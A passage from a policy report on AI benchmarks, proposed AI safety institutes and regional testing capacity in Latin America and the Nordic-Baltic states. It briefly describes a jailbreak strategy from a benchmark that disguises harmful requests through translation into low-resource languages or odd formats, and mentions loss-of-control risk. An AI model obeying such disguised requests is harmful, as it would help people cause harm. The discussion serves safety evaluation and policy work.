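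La Leaderboard is still more useful for Spain than for Latin America. Of its 66 datasets, 44 are in Catalan, Basque or Galician, and the 22 in Spanish include material from Spain as well as Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. It covers little of safety, although it includes a test of stereotypes. *The #Somos600M Project* (2024) describes plans to add more tests for bias and hate speech to the leaderboard, and to check whether a model uses the right variety of Spanish.

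*SESGO* (Spanish for "bias") focuses on Latin American stereotypes. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,156 prompts around popular sayings about gender, race, class and migrants. Most of the team work at the Universidad de los Andes and the company Quantil, both in Bogotá. One prompt uses a saying about laziness, describes a Black and a white football player, and asks the model which player fits a description. In the ambiguous version, the only correct answer is that there is not enough information. Another version adds facts that settle the answer. The researchers also ask each question in positive and negative forms to detect whether a model favours one group whatever the question.

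They combine accuracy and bias in a single score:

bias score = ± √[(1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²]

T is the share of answers that are wrong and disadvantage the marginalised group, and O is the share that are wrong and disadvantage the other group. The sign shows which group suffers more, and a score closer to zero is better. For example, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes all harm the marginalised group, scores √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. A second model that is right only 60 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes harm both groups equally, scores 0.40. The formula ranks the first model higher even though it discriminates and the second does not. An agency that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore ask for T and O separately.

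LatamQA measures cultural knowledge with 23,499 questions. Karmim, Pino and colleagues built them from Wikipedia articles about 20 countries, as described in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, and a language model wrote the questions and the wrong answers. One question asks on which day of the month people in Argentina and Uruguay traditionally eat ñoquis (the 29th). The researchers work mainly at the Universidad de Chile, CENIA and the French institute Inria, and they ran the models on a French public supercomputer.

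All nine models with results did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The gap was 2.2 percentage points for Mistral-large and 6.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The two sets contain different questions, and some of the gap may be due to the Spain set being easier. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models. Karmim and colleagues left the row for Latam-GPT blank, to be filled after its official release.

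These benchmarks test what a model learned in training, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested four AI assistants and three search engines on 1,901 events in nine countries. The events were too recent for the models to know from training, so the assistants had to search. The assistants reproduced the inequalities of ordinary search engines and sometimes made them worse, which could narrow the range of sources people see.

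### Indigenous languages and Brazilian exams

The organisers and participants of AmericasNLP, a series of research workshops on the Indigenous languages of the Americas, maintain tests of translation and of natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both tests in La Leaderboard's collection cover ten Indigenous languages: Aymara, Asháninka, Bribri, Guaraní, Náhuatl, Otomí, Quechua, Rarámuri, Shipibo-Konibo and Wixarika. By February 2025, La Leaderboard had received these tests but not yet published scores for them. It had also received a set of questions in Aymara, Guaraní, Náhuatl, Quechua and Tehuelche.

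These benchmarks measure capability, but they could save a safety team a lot of wasted work. If a model cannot tell that two Quechua sentences contradict each other, its failure to refuse a harmful request in Quechua may only mean that it didn't understand the request. Testers would need to check that the model has a basic understanding of the language before drawing conclusions about its safeguards.

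In Brazil, researchers often turn public exams into benchmarks. BLUEX uses entrance exams from the University of São Paulo and the State University of Campinas. Other benchmarks use ENEM, the national exam for school leavers, or the exam that law graduates must pass to practise. Public bodies and the bar association write the exams, while academics and volunteers maintain the test sets. Each question has an official answer, and officials can compare a model's results with those of human candidates. Old exams are easy to find online, so models may have trained on them, and testers should use each year's new exam as soon as it appears.

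### Are safeguards weaker in the region's languages?

Recent evidence for Latin America is mixed on whether models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training text. Researchers have worried about this problem since at least 2023.

Robles and colleagues found that techniques for reducing bias in English did not transfer effectively to Spanish. This supports the claim, but their test concerns stereotypes in a model's answers. A model could repeat a prejudice about migrants and still refuse to help with fraud.

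MiJaBench found the same broad pattern of protection in Portuguese as in English, but the gap between the best- and worst-protected groups in both languages was about 9 percentage points in Portuguese and 20 in English. Brito and colleagues think the gap is smaller because models working in Portuguese have learned fewer of the distinctions made in American debates. The Portuguese and English prompts came from different collections and covered different sets of groups, so the benchmark cannot show whether Portuguese safeguards are weaker overall.

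The evidence on Indigenous languages is indirect. One of MiJaBench's strategies disguised requests by translating them into languages with little training data or by using unusual formats. Models refused these requests more often than any others, which seems to contradict the claim that safeguards are weaker in such languages. But because the strategy mixes translation with changes of format, the result is weak evidence of how models respond to someone who simply writes in Guaraní. The International Network found only slightly weaker safeguards outside English, but it tested no Indigenous language of the Americas. Safeguards might be much weaker in Shipibo-Konibo, or the model's replies might be too poor to help anyone do harm.

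In LatamQA, all nine models answered questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America better in Spanish than in English translation, and six of the nine answered questions about Brazil better in Portuguese than in English. Developers evidently have enough text in both languages to train capable models. They should also be able to train and test safeguards in those languages, so weaker safeguards for users who write in Spanish are not inevitable.

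A direct test would use the same harmful requests in every language, adapted by native speakers and mixed with harmless requests. Testers could use Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua and Guaraní, and have people grade a sample of replies in each. With about 700 prompts per language, roughly the size of the International Network's English set, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptable replies from 90 to 85 per cent.

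### Why the region's benchmarks do not test dangerous capabilities

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. They grew out of research on language and culture, and their authors are mainly computer scientists, linguists and social scientists. A dangerous-capability evaluation also needs specialists such as virologists and security engineers. The region has such specialists, but they would have to join a testing team and learn how to evaluate models.

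Academic openness is another obstacle. Brito and colleagues released all their data and scripts so others could reproduce and extend the work. A regional team could not release tests on cyberattacks or pathogens so freely. It would need secure storage, vetted staff and an agreement on who may see the results. University researchers under pressure to publish also have little incentive to do secret work.

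Multiple-choice questions and tests that score a single reply cannot measure what an AI agent can achieve over hours of work with software tools. Latam-GPT would be a low priority for agent tests because it is weaker than Llama 3.1 Instruct on most general skills. Testers in the region would learn more by testing the foreign models that its citizens and ministries already use.

Even so, people who have built a benchmark have learned to design fair questions, find faulty data and check an automatic grader against human judgement. Rivero says Latam-GPT has given practical training to hundreds of technologists and data scientists, and he considers this capacity more valuable than competing with the largest companies. The projects also share some people. María Grandury of SomosNLP and Sebastian Cifuentes, who co-wrote LatamQA, are both listed as members on Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page. A regional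 testing body could recruit from a network of people who already work together, although if a few of them left, several benchmarks could be affected at once.

### Do governments use the results?

It is unclear whether any government in the region has used these benchmarks to choose, restrict or withdraw an AI system. Brazil helped fund MiJaBench as research, which does not oblige its ministries to act on the results.

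A regional AI report in the repository of CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, calls for rigorous evaluation of models' reasoning, safety and alignment with human goals. It also proposes measuring both the quality of AI use and how many people have adopted AI.

Latam-GPT may provide the first practical case. TeleSemana reports that CENIA plans case studies in education, health and public services under its agreement with Microsoft. The model card advises against using Latam-GPT in fields including education and health without additional controls, and it makes whoever deploys the model responsible for evaluating it. A participating hospital or ministry would therefore need to test the finished service, including the filters and instructions added to the model. For an AI tutor in a Peruvian school, that could mean checking its mathematics, knowledge of Peruvian history, treatment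 of pupils with disabilities, and replies to dangerous requests in Spanish and Quechua.

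## Why does Latin America have no AI safety institute, and what has been proposed?

No Latin American government appears to run a national AI safety institute, and the only reported announcement of one came from Brazil. A hospital in Brazil or a school in Peru that wanted an independent test of a chatbot would therefore have no national institute to ask.

Latin American governments have not explained why they have no AI safety institute, but their laws and budgets suggest some reasons. Most lawmakers have followed the EU in regulating how companies use AI, which leaves much of the testing to the companies. Governments have spent mainly on computers and home-grown AI, and much less on checking models from abroad. The developers of the leading models are all based outside the region, so few officials have had to deal directly with any of those developers.

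### Brazil's announcement and its planned centre

All Tech Is Human, an American non-profit organisation, reported that at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Brazil announced a safety institute focused on environmental applications. An official text is hard to find, and nearly two years later there is no sign of the institute. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, lists a more modest outcome from the summit. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, and its French counterpart agreed to cooperate more closely, and discussed regulatory sandboxes and AI governance.

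In Paris during the summit, researchers from Rio de Janeiro and more than 40 members of a worldwide network of research centres discussed a design for a Brazilian institute. The Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI) published the design later that year as *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), which stated that the country had no such institute. The reported announcement may have grown out of these talks, although the design has no environmental focus.

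The Brazilian government has separately planned a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. The national AI plan sets aside R$40 million (about US$7 million) for it, compared with R$260 million for a centre for AI in industry. The science ministry (MCTI) reported in *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025) that 25 of the plan's 54 actions had delivered results by November 2025 and another 15 had begun. It is unclear whether the transparency centre is among the 14 that had not started.

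In August 2026 Brazil's government announced R$2.2 billion for AI infrastructure, 55 times the budget of the transparency centre. The package includes a supercomputer, a Brazilian cloud service and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*. Infox.ru's *Лула да Силва объявил о планах Бразилии создать собственный ИИ* (2026) reported that President Lula announced plans for a sovereign Brazilian AI system after winning re-election in October. Testers could use the supercomputer if the government reserved time on it for them.

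### Would Brazil's AI bill create a power to test models?

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338, in December 2024, but the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 5 November 2026 (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the deputy in charge was still writing his report and the two houses had to agree on a text (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). A month later the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). By 1 October deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

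The bill would set up a national AI supervision system, which the ANPD would coordinate. According to CEBRI's summary of the Senate's text, the supervising authority could conduct audits, evaluate whether AI systems pose excessive risks, and impose sanctions. These powers would meet the first of the six requirements, a usable mandate. But the bill makes companies responsible for routine safety tests of high-risk systems, and it does not create or fund a safety institute.

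A rival bill, PL 2668/2025, has the same weakness. It would require regular audits of high-risk systems, but a company could use its own specialist staff instead of an independent auditor, according to *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an O Globo article carried by Grupo de Diarios América. The ANPD would set the audit criteria. A Chamber committee approved the bill in August 2026, and it has three more committees to pass.

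A third text, a companion bill the government sent to Congress, comes closer to providing for testing. It would let federal bodies support infrastructure for evaluating the safety and transparency of AI applications and models. In the wording reproduced by IAB Nacional (2026), the Brazilian bar institute, federal bodies "poderão" (may) provide this support, so a future government could decline to spend anything. Still, the clause would give officials a clear legal basis for funding a testing laboratory.

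Other countries have concentrated on how people use AI. Peru's 2023 law mostly stated aims, but the government added firmer rules in 2025. Employers who use AI to recruit or dismiss staff must now provide human oversight, keep records and be open about how the algorithm works. El Salvador passed an AI law in 2025, and Chile's Congress is considering a 2024 bill that combines strict duties for high-risk uses with regulatory sandboxes and help for small companies. These details come from *Latin America follows EU model on regulation* (Deslandes, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association. None of the three countries has set up a safety institute.

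The records that Peru requires would help someone investigate an unfair dismissal, but they don't replace testing the software. Andrea Saffie, a Chilean lawyer whom Deslandes interviewed, warns that extensive duties on testing and incident reporting can strain regulators with few resources. Even the EU, with far more money and staff, has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A shared testing team could relieve some of the strain, since several regulators could use the same engineers.

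### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

The most detailed plan in the region is for an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, wrote it with support from CEBRI. The word "opportunities" reflects ITS Rio's view that the first safety institutes concentrated too much on risk, and that a second wave should also help countries benefit from AI.

The AISO would be an advisory body with no power to make or enforce rules. It would have three functions:

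- research, which in the existing institutes includes safety tests of the most advanced models;
- practical guidance, such as technical guidelines, joint testing exercises and shared methods;
- cooperation, both among Brazilian organisations and with institutes abroad.

The proposed institute would be a "hub of hubs" that adapts existing methods before it writes new ones. This approach would suit Brazil well. For example, a team could run the International Network's public tests in Portuguese and add the prompts from MiJaBench, the Brazilian safety benchmark.

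The proposal leaves open who should run the AISO. One option is an independent centre that brings together government, companies, academics and civil society, as Brazil's Internet Steering Committee does. No single group could easily take over such a centre, but officials would find it harder to take part formally. The other option is a government body with strong outside participation, which would have difficulty raising money from anyone except the state. People consulted for the proposal suggested public funding, private funding or a mixture, possibly through an existing science institute.

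They also foresaw several other difficulties.

| Difficulty | Proposed answer | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with existing bodies | Give them voluntary technical support | Who leads when two bodies could run the same test |
| Shortage of experts | Let outside specialists contribute in short, regular pieces of work | Who does long tests and confidential work |
| Companies know more than officials | Work closely with companies, for the common good only | How to stay independent of the companies under test |
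| Duplicated methods | Share and adapt methods from abroad | Who writes tests for Brazilian law and dialects |

The overlap could become an advantage. Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, already sets standards, assesses whether products meet them and runs its own AI centre. Some of the people consulted suggested building the AISO on Inmetro. France's institute, INESIA, similarly brings together the national measurement laboratory, the cybersecurity agency and other bodies without creating a new legal entity. A Brazilian version could start with staff from Inmetro and the ANPD, without waiting for PL 2338.

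CEBRI notes that the existing institutes are all government-run. Developers may hesitate to give unreleased models to an independent body in which their competitors have a vote. One compromise is South Korea's consortium of companies, universities and research institutes, which the government supervises. The AISO could also keep companies on an advisory board and let only public employees handle confidential tests.

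Microsoft, which sells AI products that the institute would have to test, partly funded the proposal. The company is also a member of CEBRI, along with Amazon Web Services, Google and Huawei. These ties do not make the design wrong, and the authors disclose the funding, but they are a reason to look carefully at the preference for an advisory body and the suggestion of private money. If companies help pay, they should contribute to a common fund and have no say in which models the institute tests or what it publishes.

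In March 2025 the authors discussed the design with more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government bodies. The participants did not fully agree on the institute's purpose. Some wanted it to concentrate on safety and on "red lines", uses of AI that no one should permit, such as social scoring. Others wanted it to help Brazil produce technology instead of only buying it. A small institute would have trouble doing both. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that spending on safety itself helps emerging economies to innovate. If they are right, an institute could justify its budget through safety testing alone.

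ITS Rio published *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* in September 2025 and presents it as a way to start a national debate. The proposal includes no budget, staffing level or timetable, and it does not explain how the institute would obtain computing power or early access to models. The Brazilian government does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

### Regional institutes for states that cannot afford their own

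Brazil could probably pay for a modest institute alone, but Honduras or Jamaica would find it much harder. According to Levy Daniel, Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the red-teaming organisation Humane Intelligence, is one of the experts who favour regional institutes for this reason. These institutes would serve the Global Majority, meaning the countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What the Global AI Governance Conversation Misses* (2024), Chowdhury urged technology companies in *Foreign Policy* that year to build strong safeguards as they expand access to AI, especially for people who are new to it.

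Levy Daniel suggests starting with the ministerial process. Regional institutes would also give governments test results to bring to international talks on safety standards. The suggestion is only a sentence or two long and does not specify the host, members, budget or tests.

In January 2025 Encode Justice (2025), a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, also called for a study of the obstacles to safety institutes in the Global South within six months, with plans to create the institutes within two years. The two-year deadline is next month, and no such study seems to have been published.

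Researchers have since launched a Global South AI Safety Research Network. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* summarises the launch, where speakers gave an example of why local tests matter. An AI model had translated a local expression for "waters have broken" as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that made this mistake could miss the start of labour. A research network can collect such cases and turn them into tests, but health ministries would not have to act on the results unless governments gave the network a mandate.

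### A national institute or a joint body?

Latin American governments could create a shared institute in two ways. One country, most likely Brazil, could build a national institute and offer its services to neighbours. Alternatively, several countries could found a joint body with a common budget and staff. It would resemble the intergovernmental council that ministers proposed in 2023, but with a team of testers.

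Levy Daniel sees changes of government as a risk to any regional agreement, but they also threaten national institutes. A national institute depends on one government, whereas a joint body can spread the risk among its members if its rules are right. Suppose each government has an 80 per cent chance of keeping up its payments for four years, whatever the others do.

- A national institute has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its funding.
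- A joint body with five equal contributors, which can continue with any three of them, has a 94 per cent chance.
- A joint body that closes unless all five keep paying has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵).

The 94 per cent figure is optimistic, because elections in neighbouring countries often swing the same way. The advantage also disappears if Brazil pays most of the bill, because the institute could not survive without Brazil. But the gap between the last two figures is large enough to guide the design. A founding agreement should let the institute continue when a member leaves, and members should pay several years in advance.

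Brazil and Argentina, the two largest countries in South America, still disagree about whether to regulate AI, and the split widened in 2026. Argentina stayed out of the Ibero-American AI alliance, and in August Brazil joined WAICO, a China-led AI governance organisation, according to IstoÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026). IstoÉ presents WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American initiative.

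A joint body that tried to write common rules would probably fail because of this disagreement, but one that only ran tests and published the results might not. Argentina could use the results to reassure investors or buyers, and Brazil could use them to enforce its law. Latin American countries also lack the EU's common base of law. As Saffie points out, their rules on data, consumers and cybersecurity differ, so a joint team would have to report what a model did and let each country judge whether it was legal.

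A Brazilian institute's main advantage is that it could start without Argentina's agreement. But it would put Portuguese first, while most of Brazil's neighbours need tests in Spanish. Some neighbours might also suspect it of promoting Brazilian policy. Uruguay or Chile would be more likely to trust the results if their own staff had helped write the questions and grade the replies.

Access to models is the hardest problem for either kind of institute. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so foreign companies have an interest in keeping its regulator satisfied. If PL 2338 passes, the authority's audit powers could help a Brazilian institute get test accounts and documents. A joint body would have no such powers unless its members gave them to it, although a developer might prefer one joint agreement to ten separate national ones.

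Britain's experience suggests that the US government, as well as the developers, may have a say in who gets early access to unreleased models. Brazil's partnership with Huawei and its membership of WAICO could make American companies and officials more cautious about granting it access, though none appears to have said so publicly. A joint body that included Brazil might meet the same caution. Either a Brazilian institute or a joint one could begin by testing models that are already public.

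On balance, a national institute is a more realistic first step than a joint body, because one government can create it quickly with staff it already has. The institute should give neighbouring countries a formal role from the start. For example, Brazil could provide the computers and the Portuguese tests, while Chile and Uruguay each send two people to build the Spanish tests, under an agreement that lets every participant publish the results. A separate joint body could take over later if the work continued through one or two changes of government.

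### Which risks should come first?

People in the region also disagree about what an institute should test. In Brazil, officials and experts discuss existential risk and the loss of human control over AI agents, but emphasize immediate harms more. Grupo de Diarios América lists disinformation, manipulated images of children, algorithmic discrimination and effects on jobs.

Some critics go further and argue that work on catastrophic risk makes present harms worse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say it takes money, attention and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems already hurt. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a milder criticism at a Brookings (2025) webinar. She said that discussion of AI safety often puts Western views and technical risks first and neglects wider social harms and cultural differences, and that, as a result,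 AI systems perform poorly in many places and reinforce bias.

On the other side, researchers point out that a catastrophe caused by a model from California would also affect Latin America. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too powerful for general release because of its ability to exploit security flaws. Danielle Ayres, who directs information security at the Brazilian presidency's security office, said in June that the country was watching such systems closely. *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais* (Lacombe, 2026) reports that she did not consider Brazil to be in a weak position, but saw the speed of change as the main challenge. Without testers of its own, Brazil has to rely largely on what Anthropic and foreign institutes disclose about the model.

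Some researchers think concerns about digital sovereignty overlap with concerns about losing control of AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could cause "gradual disempowerment". On this view, companies and states need people's work and consent less as AI improves, so people slowly lose influence over them, without any sudden takeover. Latin American writers have long described a similar loss of control in countries that depend on foreign technology and capital. People who worry about digital sovereignty may therefore already share part of the concern about losing control of AI.

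Foreign foundations fund most of the region's research on catastrophic risk, and they would probably not have spent that money on studies of bias in Bogotá or Recife instead. A public institute, however, would face a trade-off, because a team of ten that spent a year studying the risk of biological weapons could not spend that year on chatbots that give pensioners bad advice.

The trade-off is smaller for some tests than for others. A team that tests whether a model will help with an everyday crime, such as by writing a convincing phishing email in Portuguese, could go on to test whether an agent can break into a network. Biological tests need secret material and specialists whom Britain's institute can already afford. A new Latin American institute would add most by testing fraud, cyberattacks, discrimination and medical advice in the region's languages, and relying on partners for the biological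 work. It would still need at least a few people who can understand the partners' findings and explain them to ministers.

### Buenos Aires and the supply of staff

Some of those people are already in training. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded, is probably the region's largest community for research on the safety of advanced AI. It has a couple of hundred members and is closely linked to the University of Buenos Aires. Members take courses that BAISH runs with the training organisation BlueDot and attend weekly workshops where they rebuild the experiments from recent safety papers. A six-month scholarship called AISAR provides a mentor and a stipend for a first research project.

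Several of the group's projects are relevant to testing. Members have studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing, and whether a debate between two models can help a person judge a difficult answer. They have also built tools to make tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks more reliable, work that is unusual in the region. Much of this work comes from short research competitions, so few projects have had the time, computing power or money to become lasting programmes.

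AI Safety Brazil and CEGIA do similar work in Brazil, with more attention to public debate and policy. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales publishes Spanish-language research on catastrophic risks and covers Latin America, although it is based in Spain.

Two of the best-known training programmes have closed: Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The region's oldest groups date only from 2022, so few of their members have the experience to lead a testing team.

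Most of the funding comes from abroad. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants. Other money comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety.

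The groups are fragile because they depend on a few donors. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, outreach programmes in the region were cancelled because its owners' donations stopped. Foreign funding can also make local universities and ministries wary, since the groups may appear to serve someone else's agenda. A government could avoid both problems by hiring people from these groups and paying their salaries itself.

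The potential staff and the political support are also in different countries. The strongest AI safety community is in Argentina, whose government is reluctant to regulate AI, while the most developed proposal for an institute is in Brazil. A Brazilian institute could offer remote jobs or open a small office in Buenos Aires, which would give it native Spanish speakers.

Otherwise many of the best people will continue to leave. Renan Araújo, a Brazilian, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The AISO's designers used its study of existing safety institutes as a guide. Other researchers from Argentina, Brazil and Peru work on AI risks in Britain and elsewhere. Even if they did not move back, they could advise an institute at home or join it as visiting staff.

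## What has Nordic-Baltic cooperation on AI set up?

The Nordic and Baltic states have a joint AI centre with a published budget, which Latin American governments lack. The centre, New Nordics AI, opened in October 2025 to help companies and public bodies use AI. Neither it nor any other joint government body in the region appears to test AI models, although in September 2026 several of the region's leaders called for independent testing.

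### The two forums

The Nordic Council of Ministers is the official body through which the Nordic governments work together. It has a budget, a secretariat in Copenhagen and a presidency that changes every year. The Baltic states are not members, but their ministers join the Nordic ministers to discuss digital policy. The Council's *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024) sets out the two groups' shared aim to become the world's most digitally integrated region by 2030.

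The Nordic-Baltic Eight is a group made up of Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden. It has no budget or secretariat, so the country holding the presidency organises its meetings. Estonia holds the presidency in 2026 and hosted the prime ministers in Tallinn in June. They met mainly to consult before a NATO summit, according to *NB8 summit in Estonia* (Zduńczyk, 2026).

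The prime ministers can make commitments as the Nordic-Baltic Eight, but other bodies have to fund them and carry them out. A joint testing team would need a formal employer, such as the Council of Ministers, a national agency or a new organisation.

### From the 2018 declaration to "shared and secure AI capabilities"

Nordic and Baltic ministers signed their first joint declaration on AI in Stockholm on 14 May 2018 (Nordic Council of Ministers, *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, 2018). They wanted better access to data for public services, ethical guidelines, and common standards for hardware and software, and they agreed to avoid "unnecessary regulation". Sweden took charge of the cooperation (Government of Sweden, *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region*, 2018).

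By 2023 the Nordic prime ministers had become more concerned about the misuse of AI. They asked their Nordic cooperation ministers to track how people and states were using AI to spread disinformation, and to consider a joint task force, according to the Icelandic Prime Minister's Office's *Nordic digital resilience* (2023). It is unclear whether the task force was formed.

The idea for a joint centre came from 23 experts. Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Council of Ministers that supports business, brought them together in 2023. They recommended a "Nordic Centre for Responsible AI" to help businesses develop and adopt the technology responsibly. On 30 August 2024 more than 100 leaders from government, business and research met in Copenhagen to discuss joint priorities, which they published in *Recommendations from the Nordic and Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness* (2025).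 Nordic Innovation started a pilot project at the meeting. The pilot led to Nordic Innovation's *Laying the Foundation for a Nordic and Baltic AI Center*, a plan for a centre focused on "applied AI adoption".

In Tallinn on 9 June 2026, the Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised to develop and implement "shared and secure AI capabilities", including through regional cooperation on infrastructure, data and computing capacity. They also committed to promoting responsible and secure use of AI in crisis management, security and public services.

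They did not set a budget or deadline, make any organisation responsible for the work, or mention testing models. Most of their statement concerns Ukraine, Russia and defence, so "secure" probably refers to systems that would keep working during a cyberattack or crisis. Governments could keep the promise by linking their data centres and sharing software, without checking how a model behaves. But the wording is broad enough to include a shared testing laboratory if a government proposed one.

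### Who runs and pays for New Nordics AI?

Five national organisations founded the centre: AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme from Denmark, TEK Norge from Norway and Almannarómur from Iceland. AI Finland is a business network, and Almannarómur works on language technology for Icelandic. None of the five is a regulator, so the centre can't compel a company to hand over a model or withdraw a faulty product.

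The Nordic Council of Ministers is giving the Nordic-Baltic AI center DKK 30 million (about €4 million) over three years, according to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*. In January 2025 it planned to give half that, DKK 5 million a year from 2025 to 2027, and it raised the total in June. Google, Microsoft and Nordic Innovation also contribute, according to AI Sweden's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center launched with base in Stockholm* (2025), but how much the two companies give does not appear to be public.

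New Nordics AI's main grant averages DKK 10 million a year. The British AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year, which is about DKK 570 million at 8.6 kroner to the pound, or 57 times as much. Australia's institute has around DKK 35 million a year, roughly a sixteenth of the British budget. New Nordics AI could not afford to become a small AI safety institute on its present grant, but eight governments could match the Australian budget by each paying about DKK 4.4 million a year.

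If ministers asked New Nordics AI to evaluate models, its funding from Google and Microsoft would create the same conflict of interest as company funding for the proposed Brazilian institute. That funding matters less for a centre that gives advice and arranges meetings.

The main secretariat is in Stockholm, and Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, chairs the board. The centre opened with an interim director, Mikael Ljungblom of AI Sweden. In 2026 it had two interim co-leads, Iida Lähdemäki, who was also chief operating officer of AI Finland, and Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson, who worked at Almannarómur. The compliance news service GRIP interviewed them both for *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*. The total number of staff is hard to find, but at an assumed cost of DKK 1 million per person, including overheads, the main grant would pay for about ten people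 if the centre spent nothing on projects.

### Have the Baltic states joined?

The three Baltic states joined the centre as partners on 6 November 2026, just over a year after it opened. New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* shows that their participation was only expected at the launch. It is unclear whether the new partners contribute money or have the same voting rights as the founders.

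Latvia's arrangements are the best documented. Its National Artificial Intelligence Centre, AI Latvia, is the country's contact point and signed a three-year memorandum with New Nordics AI in Riga on 21 October. According to *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network* (Šimonytė, 2026), they agreed to work on technology for the region's languages, AI in business, digital skills, and the application of the EU's AI Act. The language work could include tests in Latvian, but the memorandum's main aim is to develop and adopt AI.

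The Baltic states joined at a forum in Copenhagen, where participants received 14 recommendations for the region. These include making it easier for AI companies to work across borders, bringing AI into teacher training, and using more "validated" AI applications in healthcare. The healthcare recommendation would create work for testers, because a system that performs well on Danish patients may do worse in Lithuania, where hospitals keep different records and use different equipment. Hospitals in several countries could run the same check on their own patients and compare error rates, much as the team in Jalisco compared EyeArt with local specialists.

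### What the centre's projects have produced

The AI Act Implementation Network is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI law. Nordic Innovation funds it, and New Nordics AI leads it through Lindholmen Science Park in Sweden. Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network* describes a plan to put existing compliance software and national guidance on one platform, mainly for small companies without their own lawyers. The project runs from 2025 to 2026, but it is unclear whether the platform is open yet.

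The centre's leaders also wanted to build an AI Support Hub during 2026 for companies, public bodies and regulators. Lähdemäki told GRIP that all the countries were very interested. There is no clear sign that the hub had opened by early December.

Such advice can help a company decide which rules apply to its product and what records to keep. Some companies would then need their product tested. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to show that the software is accurate enough and check it for bias. Guðmundsson told GRIP that companies will need people who can audit AI models, and that this skill is lacking. He mainly meant audits of whether a company uses AI within the rules, rather than tests of the software itself, and suggested that lawyers and auditors might move into the field.

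The second main project is a network that brings together national organisations that develop language models, to share knowledge and identify where more investment is needed. Nordic culture ministers agreed to fund it on 29 October 2025 and asked New Nordics AI to set it up. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* (2025), the ministers were worried that developers reveal little about their training data and that models could push smaller languages aside.

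Nina Teigland of the Language Council of Norway wanted the cooperation to go further and argued that the region should develop its own models. The Nordic countries are a small market for the largest technology companies, whose interests do not always match theirs. By September 2026 the network existed, and Teigland (2026) asked in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* what the centre should do next. The ministers did not ask the network to write a shared test set, but it could easily build one on EuroEval, a benchmark for European languages that researchers in the region already maintain.

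New Nordics AI also has a project on AI and energy, and is compiling an overview of the region's AI sector. By the time of the GRIP interview, staff had listed start-ups and sources of funding, while AI Sweden was collecting examples of AI in healthcare. The co-leads hoped to publish, towards the end of 2026, a clearer account of what "responsible AI" means in the Nordic countries.

Most of the centre's known results are therefore networks, agreements and lists. That is understandable for an organisation just over a year old, and some of the work would help testers find partners. Guðmundsson said that a tool developed by the Swedish tax authority might well work in Iceland too. A test for that tool might well work there too, although someone would have to translate the questions into Icelandic and adapt them to Icelandic tax law.

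### The Nordic AI Union and a joint sandbox

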